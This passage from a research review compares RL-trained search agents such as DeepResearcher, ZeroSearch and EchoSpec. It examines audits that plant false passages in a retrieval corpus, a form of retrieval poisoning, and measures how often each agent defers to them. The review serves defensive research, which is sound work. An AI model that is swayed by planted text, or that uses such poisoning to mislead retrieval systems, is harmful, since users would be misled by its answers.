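Search skills learned on Wikipedia carry over to the web. Song and colleagues connected R1-Searcher to Google and tested it on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions such as who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. R1-Searcher, with 7 billion parameters, did 11.4% better than Search-o1, which prompts a 32-billion-parameter model to search without training it to.

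The percentages appear to be relative increases, because they then fit whole numbers of questions. R1-Searcher answered 66 of the 125 questions with its local Wikipedia. An 18.2% improvement with Google makes 78, which is 11.4% more than the 70 answered by a model more than four times its size. A lead of eight questions in 125 could easily be luck, but it is still impressive that the agent matched the larger model on a search engine it had never used.

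Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *DeepResearcher* that training on a fixed corpus is too sanitised because it assumes that the collection contains everything the agent needs, so they trained a model on live search. Each query returns the titles, web addresses and short extracts of about ten pages. If the agent asks to read some of them, a separate model reads them in segments and passes on what seems relevant. The reward is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, or −1 if the format is broken. A single training step could trigger about 4,096 requests, so they spread the work over 50 servers and reused the results of identical queries for up to a week.

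Zheng and colleagues report that their agent beat agents trained on a local corpus by up to 7.2 points and prompt-only agents by up to 28.9. These are the largest gaps across several question sets, so typical gaps are smaller. In *Careful Queries, Credible Results*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the same agent with two Wikipedia-trained agents and their own agent, WebFilter. The table gives the percentage of 512 questions from each set that each agent answered correctly, as judged by a language model.

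| Agent | Training search | Test search | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 60.0 | 76.2 | 63.0 | 47.9 |
| R1-Searcher | Wikipedia | Google | 52.3 | 79.1 | 53.1 | 65.8 |
| DeepResearcher | live web | Google | 61.9 | 85.0 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| WebFilter | live web | Google | 63.1 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 67.5 |

DeepResearcher beat both Wikipedia-trained agents on every set, but its lead over Search-R1 was under two points on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. When Dai and colleagues measured word overlap instead, Search-R1 scored higher on those two sets. DeepResearcher's largest lead over Search-R1, on 2WikiMultiHopQA, probably has more to do with the documents missing from the 2018 copy than with anything Search-R1 learned. R1-Searcher used Google in the test as DeepResearcher did, but it had trained on different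 questions and cannot open pages. The live web may well be a better place to practise searching, but these results don't show how much better.

### Why accuracy says little about judging sources

The questions in all these tests have short, settled answers, most of them on Wikipedia, so an agent that trusts the first page it reads will usually be right.

If 5% of a test's questions lead agents to a page that states a wrong answer, an agent that spots every false page can score at most five points higher than one that believes every page. On Bamboogle, that is about six questions. Better queries or better reading of long pages can easily produce a gap of that size, so neither a higher score nor an equal one shows how well an agent judges sources.

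*DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint that researchers usually benchmarked earlier search methods only on well-structured wiki sources. It introduces 275 test questions for the live web, which are a harder test of finding information, but a test of trust also needs pages with false information.

Zheng and colleagues print an example in which their agent finds the right answer with its first search and then checks it with further searches. They list this cross-checking among several behaviours that they say emerged from training. A count of how often the agent cross-checks before and after training would make this claim more convincing. Search-R1 also ran extra searches that looked like checks, and some of them only confirmed a false answer.

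Unlike agents trained on Wikipedia, DeepResearcher sees web addresses during training and loses reward when it relies on a page that contradicts the reference answer. It could learn which addresses to distrust if it met enough bad pages on its training questions. Nobody seems to have tested whether it did. Yang and colleagues did not include it among the seven released agents they audited with false passages.

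### Search results without the answer

Researchers disagree about whether noise in training is useful. Zheng and colleagues want the agent to practise on it. *LiteResearcher* treats the noise and instability of the real web as the main obstacle to large-scale training, and builds an isolated imitation of the web to shield the agent from them. They disagree partly because "noise" can mean pages that fail to load, are irrelevant or are false. Only false pages give an agent practice in doubting what it reads.

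Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used irrelevant documents as noise in *ZEROSEARCH*. They replaced the search engine with a language model that writes five documents of about 30 words for each query. To prepare it, they collected real search results and had a model judge whether each document contained enough information to answer the query. They labeled documents that did "useful" and the rest "noisy", then fine-tuned the language model to write either kind, depending on a word in its prompt.

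When the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, one useful document names Tom Dumoulin, while the noisy ones cover prize money, time gaps and the runner-up of 1978. An agent reading the noisy documents has to notice that the answer isn't there and search again. This gives it more practice in judging relevance, which training on Wikipedia already provides.

The share of noisy results grows during training. At step i of m, the chance that a search returns noisy documents is

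p = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3,

where p₀ is the chance at the start and p₁ the chance at the end. For the 7-billion-parameter model these are 0 and 0.75, so the chance is 25% halfway through the training and reaches 75% only at the last step.

Some of the invented documents contain false statements. A useful document for the Tour de France question puts Geraint Thomas third, although he won the race. Believing this doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the question is about second place. The simulator's prompt also includes the question and its reference answer, so a document that states an answer will normally state the one that earns the reward. ZeroSearch's documents therefore match the answer key more consistently than Wikipedia's articles, which sometimes disagree with it.

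Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B once on real Google results and once on simulated ones, with the same questions and reward, and tested both versions on Google. The version trained on simulated results averaged 34.5% exact match over seven question sets, compared with 32.8% for the version trained on Google and 8.8% for the model before training. The 64,000 searches in a typical run would cost about $587 through a commercial service, compared with $71 for the computers that run the largest simulator.

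Sun and colleagues did not test how readily the ZeroSearch agent believes false text, but Yang and colleagues included the released agent in their audit. It deferred to false passages more than any of the other six agents did. One copy of a false passage overturned 53.0% of its correct answers and eight copies overturned 72.9%, compared with 46.0% and 69.1% for Search-R1. With eight copies in the collection, the ZeroSearch agent retrieved the true passage on only 7.3% of questions.

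The audit tested ZeroSearch on 100-word Wikipedia passages, but it had trained on short snippets, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The difference between ZeroSearch and Search-R1 with eight copies is also small enough to be chance. Clearly, though, training with results that lack the answer did not make ZeroSearch resistant to results that state a wrong one.

### Training on altered copies of Wikipedia

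EchoSpec, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, changes the corpus, the reward and the starting point of the reinforcement learning all at once. The corpus changes are the most relevant here. For each of 3,968 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, the researchers know which Wikipedia passage states the answer, and they make altered versions of the 2018 copy around it:

- They add paraphrases of the true passage. The agent should still give the original answer.
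- They add copies of a short, unsupported claim that states a false answer. The agent should still give the original answer.
- They add copies of the same claim with the right answer in it, so that an agent can't succeed by rejecting everything worded this way.
- They edit the true passage to state a different answer. The agent should give the new answer.
- They delete the true passage and everything else that gives the answer away. The agent should abstain.

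Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from demonstrations. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts the questions, mostly on copies containing false claims, with a note in its prompt that names the Wikipedia articles leading to the answer. It needs the note because, without one, repeated false claims mislead it about as often as they mislead the smaller model. The researchers keep an attempt only if the larger model found the true passage and answered correctly, or abstained after at least three searches when the passage was missing. The larger model must also never mention the note, and it may search for an article named there only if the title appeared in the question or in a passage it had already retrieved. The researchers then remove the note and fine-tune the smaller model on the 3,582 remaining attempts.

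The reinforcement learning runs for 200 steps, with half the attempts on the ordinary copy of Wikipedia and half on altered copies. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the true passage and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining earns 1 when the evidence is missing and 0 when it is present. A wrong answer earns −0.1. The agent also earns a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the true passage and the articles that lead to it, whatever it then answers.

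An agent that has found the evidence still gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 9%. For an agent that hasn't, the threshold rises to 0.1/(0.25 + 0.1), or 29%, because unsupported answers earn a lower reward. The reward therefore encourages the agent to keep searching, or to abstain, when it has only an unsupported claim.

Search-R1 got the question about William Flannery's employer wrong after one search. The EchoSpec agent also saw the false copies in its first results, along with the article that names William Randolph Hearst. It then searched for Hearst twice, found the passage that gives 1887, and answered correctly.

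### Fewer false answers and more refusals

The next table compares agents that are all built on Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns come from the audit's 1,114 questions. The last column gives the average exact match over seven ordinary question sets. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 8 copies | Found the true passage, 8 copies | Exact match, ordinary questions |
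|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 28.8 |
| Search-R1 | 46.0 | 69.1 | 13.3 | 38.4 |
| Exact-match training on the same questions | 35.2 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 36.5 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 34.9 |

With eight copies, EchoSpec halved the untrained model's deference. Deference was 30.4% in the version built on Qwen2.5-3B and 30.6% in the one built on Llama-3.1-8B, and the results were similar when Yang and colleagues used retrievers the agent had not trained with. Ordinary search training had not raised Llama's deference, but EchoSpec still lowered it, so the method does more than reverse an increase caused by that training.

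The average of 28.9% combines two halves of the test with very different results. The agent deferred on 19.0% of its correct answers when Qwen3-32B, which also wrote the false claims for training, wrote the false passages, and on 38.8% when Phi-4 wrote them. It found the true passage about as often in both cases. The gap came from questions on which it missed that passage. On those, it deferred to 31.9% of the Qwen3 claims and 57.0% of the Phi-4 claims, and it abstained twice as often on the Qwen3 ones.

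The agent had apparently learned to recognise how one model writes unsupported claims. This fits the argument that an agent learns to use a warning sign only if the sign appears in training, and it suggests that an agent trained on one kind of bad page will resist other kinds less well. The web has many more than two styles of bad page, so the 38.8% is probably the better guide to results there, and even that may be optimistic.

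EchoSpec's exact match on ordinary questions is 3.5 points below Search-R1's. It answers 74.2% of them and refuses the rest. On the questions it answers, EchoSpec is right 46.4% of the time and Search-R1 43.6%, which adds about two points to EchoSpec's overall score. Search-R1 gets about 22% of the refused questions right, so refusing them takes nearly six points off. Whether the refusals are worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, so they surely are for questions about medication but not for a pub quiz.

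Some of the refusals came when the evidence was available. The Qwen version abstained on 37.6% of the audit's questions when the evidence was deleted and on 27.8% when it was intact, a gap of about ten points, compared with five to ten for the untrained models in the audit. The Llama version distinguished the two cases much better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0%, but Yang and colleagues trained it only once.

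EchoSpec also misses some correct answers that it could have copied. When the Qwen3 test set contained eight copies of the *true* claim, Search-R1 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and EchoSpec 44.2%. The reward encourages this, because a correct answer without the supporting passage receives only a quarter of the full amount. On a corpus where most repeated claims are true, an agent like this would do worse than one that readily believes them.

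A filter can provide some of the same protection without training. TrustRAG, an existing method, looks for clusters of similar passages in the search results and removes those it classifies as planted. Added to the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, it cut deference with eight copies to 22.8%, lower than EchoSpec's rate. It helped much less with a single copy (35.4%), because there was no cluster to find, and it also removed genuine evidence that appeared in several versions.

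### Separating the corpus, the reward and the demonstrations

Yang and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time and retrained the agent after each removal. These runs come closest to testing which part matters.

| Version of EchoSpec | Deference, 1 copy | Deference, 8 copies | Abstention, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 14.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Demonstrations only, no reinforcement learning | 20.8 | 47.2 | 33.1 |
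| Reinforcement learning only, no demonstrations | 45.4 | 69.4 | 32.5 |
| No penalty for wrong answers | 12.9 | 29.3 | 20.6 |
| Full reward for unsupported correct answers | 16.8 | 31.1 | 39.6 |
| No bonus for finding evidence | 16.2 | 29.1 | 40.7 |
| Demonstrations from the 7-billion-parameter model | 19.8 | 51.5 | 36.9 |

The demonstrations matter most. With eight copies, the agent trained without them deferred on 69.4% of its correct answers, no better than an agent with ordinary exact-match training. Yang and colleagues describe this run as the full method without its first stage, so the agent should have encountered false and missing passages throughout the reinforcement learning. If so, unreliable text in the training corpus is not enough by itself to reduce deference. The agent also has to keep searching after it finds a false claim, and do so often enough for the reward to reinforce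 that behavior, as the locked-chest experiments would predict.

The quality of the demonstrations also matters. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own demonstrations, with the same notes in its prompt, deference with eight copies was 51.5% instead of 28.9%.

Removing the penalty for wrong answers barely changed deference, leaving it at 29.3% with eight copies, but lowered abstention on deleted evidence from 37.6% to 20.6%. So the penalty trains the agent to abstain when it lacks an answer, and something else trains it to disregard false copies. Believing a false claim and failing to abstain are often discussed as one problem, but this result is a good reason to treat them separately.

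The altered corpora are the most likely reason for the improvement from 47.2% to 28.9% during the reinforcement learning that followed the demonstrations. Removing any one of the penalty, the lower reward for unsupported answers and the bonus made little difference, and all these runs still rewarded correct answers on the altered corpora. This conclusion rests on elimination, though. The researchers removed the three reward terms one at a time, mostly in single runs, and one term may have made up for the loss of another. No run kept the same demonstrations and reward but used the ordinary copy of Wikipedia for reinforcement learning, which would measure the effect of the corpus in this stage.

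Even a clear result would concern only one kind of reliability. EchoSpec's search results have no web address, author or date, so the agent can't learn to prefer one publisher to another. The agent also gets full reward for adopting the answer in an edited Wikipedia passage. It learns to follow a chain of facts to the article that should answer the question, and then to believe that article. This is sensible in a corpus where one passage is known to be authoritative, but on the web the agent would have to work out for itself which page to trust.

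### Choosing better sources and relying on memory

Some methods are designed to keep bad pages out of the results instead. Dai and colleagues' WebFilter agent trains on live Google results and gets extra reward for using search operators, such as "site:" to restrict a query to one website or "after:" to exclude old pages. Its prompt also includes an instruction to prefer trusted sites, with wikipedia.org and gov.cn as examples.

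If the format is right, the reward is 0.4 for an answer that a judge model accepts, up to 0.4 for word overlap, and 0.2 if the judge decides the search operators helped. A completely wrong answer still gets 0.1 if the agent used an operator. This gives the agent a reason to try operators early in training, when it rarely answers correctly. Dai and colleagues report that operator use rose from 10% to 75%, but that count includes operators such as AND and the minus sign, which don't necessarily restrict the source.

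The best comparison with standard training is DeepResearcher, which uses the same base model and live search but rewards only the answer. WebFilter leads it by 0.4 to 1.2 points in the table above, or two to six questions out of 512. Gains this small are hard to tell from chance, and Dai and colleagues' main results again measure only accuracy. An agent that restricts its searches to Wikipedia may also do well on these questions because the answers came from there. That could still be a good policy in practice, but a person wrote the list of trusted sites, and the agent only learned to use it.

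*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to decide when to prefer its memory to the passages it receives. The paper's baseline, ordinary GRPO, is more informative about the effect of the corpus because it trains on the same mixture of good and bad passages without a special reward for doubt. It recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the untrained model lost to misleading text. However, preferring memory doesn't help when the model doesn't know the answer.

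### The experiment that would isolate the corpus

None of these studies trains one model with one reward on two corpora of different reliability and then tests both agents with false passages. Some come close. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of the 2018 copy, but the versions differed in completeness, and they measured only accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared Google with simulated results under one reward, but also measured only accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested trust, but every version of their method used the altered corpora.

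Yang and colleagues' set-up would need only a small change. One agent would get the full EchoSpec training, and another would get the same questions, reward and number of steps on the unaltered copy of Wikipedia. The second agent would also need different demonstrations, because more than half of those they kept come from altered copies. It would be cleaner to record both agents' demonstrations on ordinary Wikipedia and vary the corpus only during reinforcement learning. A full EchoSpec run takes about two hours on four GPUs, so even several repetitions of each version would take little compute.

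If the two agents deferred equally often, the clean corpus could hardly be the main cause of over-trust in this setting, and the reward or the base model would be a more likely cause. If the agent trained on unreliable text deferred much less, even to passages by a writer not included in its training, the corpus would explain at least part of the over-trust. Repeating the experiment with web pages, including their addresses and dates, could also show whether an agent learns to tell good sources from bad ones or becomes more suspicious of everything.
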